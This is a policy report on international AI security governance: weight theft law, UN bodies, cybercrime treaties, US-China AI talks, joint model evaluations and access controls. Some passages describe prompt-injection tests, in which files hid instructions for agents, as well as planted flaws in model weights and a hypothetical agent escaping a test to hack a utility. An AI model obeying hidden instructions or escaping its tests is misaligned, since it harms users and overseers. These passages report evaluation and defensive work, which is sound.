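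Whether this method is unlawful depends on how sovereignty is understood. The African Union's members declared in 2024 that any unauthorised access by a state to computers on another's territory violates sovereignty, however small the effect, and France has taken a similarly strict view. On these views, the break-in itself is unlawful. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. Its test is whether the operation coerced another state in matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. Copying a company's file does not coerce anyone, so on the British view the theft would probably be lawful under international law, though still a crime under national law.

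The answer affects what the victim's government may do next. It can always respond with unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats. If the theft was unlawful, it may also take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts meant to make the thief comply with the law. For example, it might break into the thief's network and delete the stolen copy, if that were proportionate. A strict rule on sovereignty therefore gives developers more legal protection, but it also gives governments more legal justifications for hacking each other.

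Stolen model weights give the thief a working tool as well as information, unlike the secrets spies usually steal, but this difference is perhaps smaller than it seems. Soviet spies stole designs for the atomic bomb in the 1940s, and the law on espionage did not change. If the thief later uses the model to damage a power grid, that operation can be unlawful even if the theft was not.

In 2015, President Obama and President Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage, and the G20 leaders adopted similar wording that November. A state that copied model weights and passed them to its own AI companies would break that promise, but it could argue that keeping them for its intelligence service did not. The promise was political and not legally binding. Security firms saw Chinese commercial hacking decline for a time, but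 by 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement.

Altering the weights is more likely to be unlawful because it interferes with how a system on another state's territory works. Most governments that treat sovereignty as a rule agree that an operation violates it by causing physical damage or stopping a system from functioning. The altered model does neither at first and works normally for nearly everyone. The *Tallinn Manual* reports no consensus on interference that falls short of a loss of function. If the planted flaw later caused a blackout, few governments outside the attacker's own would defend the operation. Until then, the alteration clearly violates the supply-chain norm but is only possibly unlawful.

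In the SolarWinds operation of 2020, Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in an update to the American company's network software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and Russia used the backdoor mainly to spy. The United States responded with sanctions and expelled ten diplomats, which it could lawfully do whether or not Russia had broken international law. Governments often prefer not to say whether such an operation was illegal, because a rule they declared against a rival could also restrict their own spies.

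A developer that finds an intruder may not know for weeks whether the intruder copied the model's weights or changed them. Comparing the file's hash with one recorded earlier would show whether anyone had changed the weights. Copying, which the law treats more leniently, is harder to detect because it leaves the file unchanged.

### The UN Global Mechanism

In 2026 the UN set up a permanent forum for these disputes, the Global Mechanism, which replaces a series of temporary groups and is open to every member state. It decides by consensus, so any state, including Russia or Britain, can block it from adopting a stricter reading of the law. According to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Fostering gender-responsive approaches and human rights at the UN Global Mechanism* (2026), it works in five-year cycles, each with two two-year phases followed by a review conference.

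The Global Mechanism held its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, the same week that OpenAI announced its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. The best account is *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary that the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) drafted with AI tools and then checked. States including France, Japan and Brazil described AI as a force multiplier that helps attackers find vulnerabilities and lets people with fewer resources carry out attacks. But some participants also asked the Mechanism not to repeat discussions in other UN bodies, including those on AI governance.

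The plenary has two working groups, called dedicated thematic groups. Australia and Egypt lead one on emerging threats to critical infrastructure, including the effects of new technology. Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the other, on the skills and institutions that countries need to protect themselves. Nicaragua and Venezuela argued that all the members should choose the leaders, not the chair alone. The groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, so they had produced no results as of 5 December.

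The Mechanism also has a directory of contacts, which an earlier working group launched in 2024. More than a hundred states have joined, and each can name a diplomat and a technical specialist for others to reach in an emergency. The Paris Declaration's signatories still lack such a directory, and this one includes many countries that belong to no private network of response teams. If a British host lost a model and feared for a Kenyan power company, it could ask the British contact to warn the Kenyan one. However, nobody has to send a warning, and the recipient may know nothing about AI models. Adding an AI specialist to each country's entry would be a simple improvement that needs no agreement on the law.

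Outsiders' access to the Mechanism is disputed. States can object when a company, university or campaign group asks to take part, and UNIDIR reports that they objected to several. Some governments said that these objections deprive the meetings of expertise, while others defended them as a way to keep politics out. Losing that expertise could be serious for AI security, because developers and outside researchers hold most of the evidence about what models do. The Association for Progressive Communications, which campaigns for digital rights, fears that the Mechanism's recommendations could strengthen state control at the expense of people's rights.

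### The UN's AI panel and dialogue

Those states did not want to duplicate work done mainly by two bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025. Neither body can set binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research for governments without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and others to discuss such findings, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

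The panel could help with AI security by assessing how much models add to attackers' abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes such evidence, but a government that distrusts Britain may trust an international panel more. The United States, however, does not trust this panel much and voted against its membership in February 2026. Only Paraguay also voted against, while 117 states voted in favour.

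The panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military uses of AI. If the Global Mechanism avoids AI to prevent duplication, a military unit's attack on a developer's weights could fall outside all three. The Security Council could take up such an attack, as it did frontier AI in September, but the attacking state might hold a veto there. The Mechanism's group on emerging threats should therefore cover attacks on and by AI systems, which its title is already broad enough to include, and leave the rest of AI policy to the other bodies.

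### Two conventions on cybercrime

The norms concern what states do, while the main treaty on cybercrime is the Budapest Convention. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in 2001. It has about 80 parties, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe, but not China, Russia or India. Each party must make hacking a crime, preserve electronic evidence when another party asks, and keep a contact on duty at all hours.

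Russia proposed a UN convention on cybercrime, and the UN adopted one in December 2024. More than 60 states, including China, Russia and Britain, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Few states had ratified it by early 2026, and parliaments often take years to ratify treaties. Investigators will therefore have to rely on older agreements for some time.

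The two treaties treat AI-assisted crime in much the same way. Neither mentions AI, but both cover most cases because they define crimes by what a person does to a computer, not by the tool used. A criminal who wrote ransomware with a chatbot would be guilty under both treaties, but the chatbot's developer would not. Both forbid supplying a hacking tool only if someone designed or adapted it primarily for crime and the supplier meant it for that purpose. A person who retrained an open-weight model to write malware and sold it to criminals might well be guilty under this rule.

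Both treaties mostly do not cover what AI agents do unprompted, because their offences require intent. They may also not cover an engineer who sells a model's weights, since they prohibit access "without right" and the engineer may have had every right to open the file. Prosecutors would probably need a trade secrets law instead, which neither treaty obliges countries to have.

Human rights groups have strongly opposed the UN convention. It lets governments ask each other for electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. In some countries, such crimes include criticising the ruler or having a same-sex relationship. Security researchers, who often test systems without permission to find flaws, also fear prosecution for doing so. Defenders answer that the convention has a general clause on human rights and lets a state refuse a request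 it believes is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or sex.

The objection to the UN convention has less to do with its text than critics sometimes suggest, because the Budapest Convention also covers electronic evidence of any crime and defines hacking about as broadly. The main difference is who can join. Any state can join the UN convention, while a state outside the Council of Europe can join the Budapest Convention only if the existing parties agree to invite it. This openness is also the UN convention's main advantage, because a criminal who attacks with a cheap open model may live in a country that will never join the Budapest Convention. A government that joins both should use its power to refuse requests, though refusal protects nobody when two repressive governments cooperate with each other.

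The Council of Europe's separate convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, adds little to this. It requires its parties to manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people harmed by it a way to complain. It mentions security only as a possible part of measures to make AI reliable. It exempts national defence and lets states exclude activities that protect their national security. Its main use here would be to restrain what governments do in the name of AI security, such as monitoring chatbot users to catch hackers.

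### Commercial hacking tools and the Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in London in 2024 to address companies' sale of spyware, undisclosed vulnerabilities and hacking services to governments. Governments, companies and campaigners take part. In April 2025, more than 20 states backed a voluntary code of practice that asks them to control exports of these tools, supervise their own agencies' use of them and avoid buying from irresponsible sellers.

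The process doesn't try to ban the tools, because police and security testers use them lawfully. That makes it a promising model for AI intrusion agents, which are just as useful to testers. A similar code could ask governments to buy such agents only from companies that check their customers, keep logs and cut off those who misuse them. Governments are large customers, so a company might change its behaviour to keep their business, even if no law required it to. According to UNIDIR, states already complained about the spread of spyware and intrusion tools at the UN's July plenary.

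But a company that finds one country's export rules too strict can set up in another, and Israel, home to some of the best-known spyware companies, did not back the code. Open-weight models create a worse problem because there may be no seller, and illegal resellers of commercial models do not care about losing a government contract. A code of this kind would suit the expensive, specialised tools that states buy, but it would do very little about the attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in November.

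### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The most important new arrangement between states is between the United States and China. Their officials discussed AI during trade talks just before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The summit ended on 25 September with no formal AI agreement in public view, though American officials had already announced plans for an incident line, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Both governments then published almost identical statements saying they had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

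The White House and Chinese statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ in ways that could matter. The White House refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses the ordinary term. If the American side took its term to mean only the most powerful systems, the two governments would have different ideas of what to report. The White House also promised the next exchange "by" November, while China promised it "in" November.

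Most of the other details come from the US side. In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. EconoTimes points out that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing.

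Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Their governments had made a similar commitment in 2024, but only for decisions to use nuclear weapons.

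| Subject | What both governments have published | What American officials have added | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | It will cover risks and benefits | It will include methods for testing models and keeping humans in control | Who attends, and what they will share |
| Incident channel | It will exist | Either side can quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models | Who staffs it, what counts as serious, what happens after a warning |
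| Military AI | In 2024, that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons | In 2026, that humans will be involved in all major military operations | Whether "major" includes cyberattacks |

The most important open question for AI security is which military decisions the agreement covers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" ones. A missile strike would probably count as major, but an AI agent quietly breaking into a thousand foreign servers might not, even if it does more damage.

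The case for a communication channel between states is that AI incidents are easy to misread. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese company and breaks into an American water utility. American officials may think they are under attack and retaliate. A quick message from Beijing could explain what happened, but a government that had attacked on purpose could send the same message as a cover story.

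Suppose, for illustration, that half of such intrusions are accidents, and that the responsible government admits to 90% of the accidents but also claims 30% of its deliberate attacks as accidents. Claims of an accident would then be true 75% of the time. Now suppose the two governments have agreed that each message must include help that ends the intrusion, such as the agent's addresses and proof that its developer has switched it off. A government attacking deliberately would rarely want to provide such help. If it did so in only 5% of cases, and governments still reported 90% of accidents, the claims would be true about 95% of the time. The rules for what a warning must contain therefore matter at least as much as the line itself, and the two governments have not published them.

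Christopher LaRoche makes a related criticism in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes. He cites the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example, but argues that the United States and China have not agreed on when to give notice or how to respond. Earlier US-China hotlines also give reason for caution. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular tests, like those for the UN directory, would at least show whether somebody answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, which would also give staff on both sides practice.

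The American and Chinese governments each have their own reasons to keep the arrangement small. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add restrictions because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent calls that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. China objects to such barriers. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary in the state media, argues that they raise the cost of innovation for everyone, and that the dialogue can reduce misjudgements and set an example for global rules. Neither government wants the other to see how its best models work, which inspections would require but a channel for warnings does not.

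CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the September summit as lacking major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The channel seems to have similarly limited value. It may prevent one dangerous misunderstanding, which would easily make it worthwhile, but it does nothing to make either country's developers more secure. It also excludes other countries, so if the escaped agent had reached a Japanese utility, the agreement would not have committed either government to telling Japan.

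### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports his warning that AI able to improve itself "has come a lot closer in recent months". His proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Britain plans to negotiate it during its G20 presidency in 2027, but no other government has committed to it so far.

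The G20 has the right members for this, including the United States, China, Russia, India, the EU and the African Union. But it has no permanent staff, and its leaders' statements need every member's consent. Krasodomski argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. China may be willing. In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety while Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Without the United States, the compact would add little to what Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic have already signed in Paris.

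Britain also intends to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting makes sense for rules that could drive companies abroad if only one country had them, but less sense for incident disclosure, which depends on national reporting laws. Britain could require its developers and hosting companies to report stolen model weights now, and then offer the other members information from those reports as well as an agreement to sign.

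G20 leaders agreed in 2015 that no country should steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial gain, and Britain could ask them to confirm that this includes model weights. The United States has the most weights to lose, and China accepted the original wording. The confirmation would not stop intelligence services from stealing models for their own use, but it would create no new body and require no inspections, so it would avoid the American objections that threaten the rest of the compact.

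## Joint testing of models and control over who may use them

American officials expect Washington and Beijing to exchange methods for testing AI models before release. Nine countries and the EU have exchanged such methods among themselves since 2024. Their testers have become better at measuring what a model can do but have no say in who may use it. In 2026 a few American companies and the US government decided who had access, and most other countries had little influence.

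### Capabilities, safeguards and access

A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers might have it try to break into a copy of a company's network, usually with the safeguards switched off so that refusals do not hide its ability. In a safeguard test, testers leave the refusals, filters and account checks in place and try to get harmful help anyway. An access decision determines who may use the model and on what terms.

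Governments can often agree about capabilities, because a break-in either succeeds or fails. Safeguards are harder to judge, since a tester who fails to get past a filter may simply not have found the right wording. Decisions about access depend on interests as well as evidence. Suppose American and Brazilian testers agree that a model can find serious flaws in banking software within hours. Brazil may still conclude that its banks need the model at once, while the United States concludes that no foreign bank should have it, and more careful testing would not resolve that disagreement.

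### The evaluation network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States had removed "safety" from the name of its own institute six months earlier.

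The new name describes the work more accurately, because the members mostly discuss measurement. The network cannot make a developer hand over a model or delay a release, and Chatham House points out that it was not designed for political action.

After San Diego, the members published a list of agreed practices. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, state how uncertain the results are, and check the records for faults. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions the members could not settle, including how much information to share and whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm. NIST, the American standards institute, announced the same list of practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation,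 and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, which suggests that the United States was still taking part.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice, written for independent evaluators. They plan to cover agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### The joint tests

The network has published three joint tests. The United States helped lead the first, in 2024, but did not take part in the second or third. The third, in 2025, was the largest and tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of private information and one led by Britain on hacking. The members mainly wanted to improve their testing methods and did not name the models.

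For the first part, Singapore gave two models 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks, in English and eight other languages. Some requests were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing hidden instructions. The rest were easy to get wrong, for instance because two people in the address book had the same name. The tools were simulations, so no real money or data was at risk.

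In English, the larger model passed nearly 60% of the tasks and the smaller one about 24%. The failure rates somewhat overstate the danger, because human graders also failed agents for refusing harmless tasks.

Canada's testers found that hidden instructions worked less often in Farsi than in English, mainly because the models were worse at operating the tools in Farsi. As the models improve, the testers expect them to become less safe in Farsi. A government that saw only the pass rates might have thought that Farsi speakers were better protected against this kind of attack.

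The testers also checked whether AI models could replace the human markers. The models disagreed with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language, and were usually too lenient. An institute that used them to save money would therefore tend to report that agents are safer than they are.

In the second part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 hacking puzzles, in which the model has to find a hidden string of text. Each model had ten attempts at each puzzle. The testers then changed one setting at a time, such as the instructions or the available tools, and most changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could process in an attempt produced almost no extra successes, though Seah and colleagues warn that this may not be true of more capable models.

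Faults in the tests mattered more. The testers found signs of problems with the test computers in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One puzzle gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The published report also contradicts itself about which model did worse when testers made its choices more random. Although the institutes were experienced and used the same puzzles, they still had to read the transcripts to find out whether the model or the test had caused a failure.

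Pairs of governments also run tests together. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes how Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak sensitive data while doing customer service and office work.

On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes that dates from 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out work on compatible security standards, information exchange, and technical cooperation. The governments promised to share information regularly about frontier models' capabilities and new risks, but only to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated tests. The plan to send sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels is probably the most useful part, because it would let the two institutes discuss methods that are too dangerous to publish. Japan and Kenya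 belong to the network but not to the Five Eyes, so they would not see those reports.

### Relying on another government's results

Even honest and competent testers can report very different success rates for the same model. If a model breaks into a test system in 20% of its attempts, a government that allows one attempt would report 20%, while a government that allows ten and counts any success would report 89%. The network's agreement that testers should describe their methods helps because readers can then convert one figure into the other.

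Test results for safeguards are harder to apply elsewhere because the protections include filters and account checks outside the model, which a developer can change the day after a test. The developer may also use different safeguards for different customers. The network's members agree that someone should test the model and its safeguards together, but not on how to do it.

Secrecy is a harder problem because it makes the most important results the hardest for outsiders to check. To check another institute's hacking test properly, a government would need the tasks and perhaps the methods that defeated the safeguards. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argues for openness in general but would withhold this material, since attackers could misuse it and developers' models might learn the answers.

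A government may also have helped with a test it could not repeat on its own. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined every member's part in the three joint tests. The institutes that led the tests also ran the models. Kenya went from marking answers to writing ten of the fraud tasks, and its staff co-authored the results, but no published document shows Kenya running a model. The EU's AI Office ran hacking tests that others had designed.

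Adan and colleagues argue that an independent evaluator needs to be able to choose what to test, run the tests, publish the results and continue testing without a supplier's permission. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams who designed a test without controlling the computers, money and model access it required were at most partly independent. The study relies on published documents, so Kenya may have done more than they record. Still, if the other members want Kenya to rely on joint results, lending it computing power and access to models would help more than inviting it to another meeting.

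A government may also suspect that a rival tested a model leniently because the rival's own company built it. It may distrust certificates of good security practice for the same reason. Microsoft wants governments to align their test specifications and evaluators' qualifications, then accept each other's assessments where the methods are equivalent. Friendly countries could probably do this for capability tests within a few years. They would have to keep testing safeguards together, because the results go out of date quickly.

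France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start by identifying the decision a test will inform and the results that would change it. None of the joint tests was tied to such a decision, and no member had agreed to delay a release or share a model if the scores reached a certain level.

### Who could use the best models in 2026

In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and decided not to release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could secure their own systems. The US government and Britain's AISI also had access. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review, found a real jump in the ability to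 exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but left unclear how much better the model was at finding them.

Other institutions then negotiated for themselves. In May, Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, and after talks it offered the EU access. OpenAI limited the release of its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, but offered it to the European Commission and to defenders whose identity it had checked. In early June, Chatham House described the rest of the world as excluded and warned that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their security.

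At the start of June, President Trump signed the order asking developers to let government agencies test their best models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier version had allowed a longer period, and some technology companies reportedly lobbied against it. The order did not require developers to get a licence, and they could refuse the testing. Microsoft now argues that governments should make such testing compulsory for the most advanced models.

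On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the voluntary arrangement works as a licensing system in practice.

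That description seems fair, because a company that has seen the government withdraw a rival's models will think hard before refusing a request. The Information (2026) reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework in early November, so foreign governments can't easily learn what American officials look for.

### A central bank without access

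In a hypothetical small country, the central bank runs the system through which commercial banks pay each other. The country has no AI developer and belongs to neither the evaluation network nor the Five Eyes. Some of the payment system's software is commercial and widely used, and a local firm wrote the rest twenty years ago.

The bank gains from Project Glasswing without taking part. When a partner fixes a flaw in a common operating system, the bank receives the update too. But nobody with access to Mythos is searching the local firm's code, and a criminal who later gets a similar model could search it in an afternoon.

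Agreement among the world's testing institutes would not help the bank. If they all confirmed that the model finds flaws in payment systems, they would strengthen both the bank's case for getting it and the American government's case for withholding it. Anthropic might be willing to help, but it could not if export controls forbade it. A publicly available model would be easier to get, though its safeguards might divert the requests the bank needed to make.

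There are good reasons to refuse a foreign bank access to the model. If the bank has poor security, a thief could steal its login and use the model. The intelligence service of the bank's home country might also use the bank's access. From Washington's point of view, each new foreign user adds a risk to Americans, while the benefit goes mostly to people in other countries.

Approval may be of little use to the bank if it comes late. Suppose an open-weight model with the same ability appears 12 months after the restricted one, and the bank needs 5 months to search and repair its code. If the bank gets access after 3 months, it finishes 4 months before attackers can use the open-weight model, but if it gets access after 9 months, it finishes 2 months too late. A withdrawal like the 19-day one in June would shorten any margin.

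The best compromise is to give the bank the model's findings without giving it access to the model. Staff from the developer or a trusted testing institute could run the model on the bank's code, under the bank's supervision, and give the bank a list of flaws with proposed repairs. The bank would have to let foreigners see its code, which is a serious drawback if it fears their government. But the US government would have much less reason to object, because nobody at the bank could use the model against anyone else. At present, the bank can apply only to the developer, but the Financial Stability Board could help central banks agree on the conditions for such tests before an emergency.

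In the meantime, the bank can do a lot without a restricted model. Britain's NCSC found that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the autumn's AI-assisted attacks. The bank can also run an open model on its own computers, which keeps its code in-house. No foreign government can withdraw such a model, though it may be less capable than Mythos.

### Three ways to limit access

Export controls forbid companies to supply listed goods, software or services to certain foreigners without a licence. They carry legal penalties and can take effect overnight, as they did for Anthropic's customers. A company that sells over the internet may not know which of its users are foreign, so a rule aimed at foreigners can cause domestic customers to lose access too. Export controls bind only companies within the government's jurisdiction, and customers who have lost access once have a reason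 to look for a supplier in another country.

Microsoft proposes customer identity checks, known in banking as "know your customer" rules, for anyone who obtains enough computing power for a frontier model or special access to risky capabilities. The provider would have to identify the customer and whoever ultimately controls it, then watch for signs that someone had stolen or was misusing the account. Microsoft wants these checks at several points because the company that rents out computers has different information from the company that supplies the model.

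Microsoft also wants a common international minimum for customer identity checks, with agreed triggers for closer investigation and agreed records. An international standard makes sense here because criminals can sign up in whichever country has the weakest checks. Large cloud companies like Microsoft can afford the checks more easily than small competitors, so governments should watch the cost. Identity checks also fail when the customer is a dishonest reseller, and the NCSC found that some attackers get commercial models through such resellers.

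In a staged release, a developer gives a model to defenders first and to other people later. Defenders can use it before similar models spread, and the developer can widen access as it learns how people use the model. The weakness is that the developer chooses the defenders. Glasswing's partners were a sensible place to start because they run software that billions of people depend on, but a private company had no obligation to consider a small country's payment system.

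All three methods depend on somebody controlling the model. Once a developer has published the weights, that control is mostly gone:

| Method | Who applies it | Main weakness | Effect once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The government of the developer's country | Cut off friendly users along with hostile ones | None on copies that people already have |
| Identity checks | Developers, resellers and firms that rent out computers | Stolen accounts and dishonest resellers | Only the firms that rent out computers can still check |
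| Staged release | The developer | Leaves out defenders whom the developer did not choose | The defenders' head start is over |

Identity checks keep some value because the largest open models need expensive computers, which many attackers have to rent. Limits on the sale of advanced chips could also reduce the number of people able to run such models, and inspectors might one day verify those limits. Neither measure will stop an attacker with a smaller model and a few machines of their own. A government could forbid its own developers to publish dangerous models, but developers in other countries could still publish theirs.

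Restrictions can still be useful as open models spread. If the best restricted model is several months ahead of the best open one, restrictions can give defenders those months to make repairs. Governments should therefore judge restrictions by how many repairs defenders complete in that time. A restriction that keeps the central bank out until an open equivalent appears fails the bank by this measure, because it gives the bank no head start.

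### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States has a broader plan for deciding which countries it works with on AI. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies for AI, including minerals, chips, energy and data centres. By the summer it had about two dozen members. In June, 35 countries joined a separate, looser statement on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

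On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a Pax Silica meeting. They were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow within about a week, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*.

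The signatories agreed to protect two kinds of asset, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). "Sensitive technologies" include software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing skill that could give a hostile power a military or intelligence advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks, communications and the digital systems that coordinate them. Model weights would fit the first description, since they are software that a rival would want to steal. However, each country would protect them through its own laws, and the declaration calls only for stronger enforcement of those laws.

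It also proposes five working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation
- adoption of advanced AI in major industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- secure ports and industrial hubs
- security and resilience of advanced AI

The last group is the natural place to set common rules for protecting model weights or checking customers, but the signatories have not said what it will do. They also support "mutually beneficial access" to new technologies. Singapore's central bank could cite that phrase when asking Anthropic for access to a model, but the phrase does not entitle the bank to access.

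Funding is also uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found no record of how much, if any, the department had spent by mid-November. A separate plan offers up to $50 million for a system that would check the origin of sensitive cargo and speed up trusted shipments, starting in Panama.

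The declaration and the testing network have quite different members. Canada, France, Kenya and the EU take part in joint tests but were not among the ten signatories, while India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have signed but are not in the network. The United States evidently chooses supply-chain partners for what they can supply, whether or not they can test a model. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports that critics call the initiative non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

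### China's objection

The declaration does not name China, but its references to economic coercion and unauthorised transfers of technology leave little doubt that China is its main target. Asked about it the next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning repeated China's position from the Security Council debate and objected to exclusive groupings and ideological dividing lines, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, is blunter and accuses the signatories of using security as a pretext to politicise and blockade the supply chain.

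China had made a similar complaint about the Panama project in September. Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that such groupings hold back Latin America and the rest of the developing world. This argument suits China's commercial interests, but it also appeals to countries that worry about losing access to both sides' technology.

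China has been building its own grouping. In July it agreed with 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. President Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years and promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI system for weather warnings, according to Fortune (2026). The weather system will not help these countries protect their payment systems, but most of them have received less than this from Pax Silica.

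The United States may force some of them to choose. In August, Reuters saw a draft American letter to the 35 countries that had signed the June statement. The letter said, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," and warned that joining China's framework would probably exclude them from the American coalition. Kazakhstan had already joined both. *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026) reports China's reply that every country has the right to choose its partners.

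### A club of allies or a body for everyone

Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, wants American-led systems to become the world's default. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he argues that rivals use dependence on their supplies "as a leash". Commercial ambition is clearly part of his case, but a club also has security advantages. Its members can share things they would never give to everyone, such as hacking tests, early access to a restricted model or the names of suspicious customers. They can make membership conditional on good security and remove a member that leaks. A small group also moves faster. Pax Silica went from launch to a second declaration in less than a year, while one objecting state can block a decision in the UN's Global Mechanism.

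One argument for including every country is that attackers can work from any of them. If only ten countries check who rents computers there, criminals will rent them somewhere else. Banks are also connected across borders, so a successful attack on a small country's payment system could spread losses to member countries. Countries that had no part in writing a rule have less reason to enforce it, and if American companies refuse to supply them, they will probably turn to Chinese open models. But universal membership would also include hostile intelligence services, so members would sensibly share very little secret information.

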